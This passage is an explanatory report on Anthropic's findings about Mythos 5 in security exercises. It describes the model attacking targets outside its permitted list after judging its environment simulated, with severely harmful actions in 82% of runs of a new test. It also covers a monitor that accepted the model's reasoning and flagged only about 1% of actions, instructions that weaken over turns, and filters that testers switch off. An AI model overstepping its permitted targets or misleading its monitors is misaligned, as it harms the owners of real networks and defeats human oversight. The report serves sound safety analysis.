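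Anthropic now wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if the description of the environment is wrong. But instructions in the prompt can become less effective as the model takes more turns. In replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Network rules that block connections to other targets don't weaken this way.

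A monitor outside the model can still make the same mistakes as the model. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning can also hide evidence of harm. The monitor raised an alarm about the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigating when either version raised an alarm, would have covered both cases but produced more false alarms.

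The filters on Anthropic's public models would also have blocked the three incidents reported in July, but they would stop legitimate security tests too, so testers switch them off. The exercise's instructions triggered the filters before the model had done anything, and the filters flagged many actions against the intended targets. A useful monitor has to distinguish permitted targets from forbidden ones, so it needs the list of permitted targets.

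Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. It has since built such an exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the test can't measure how often they would mistake a real network for a simulated one.
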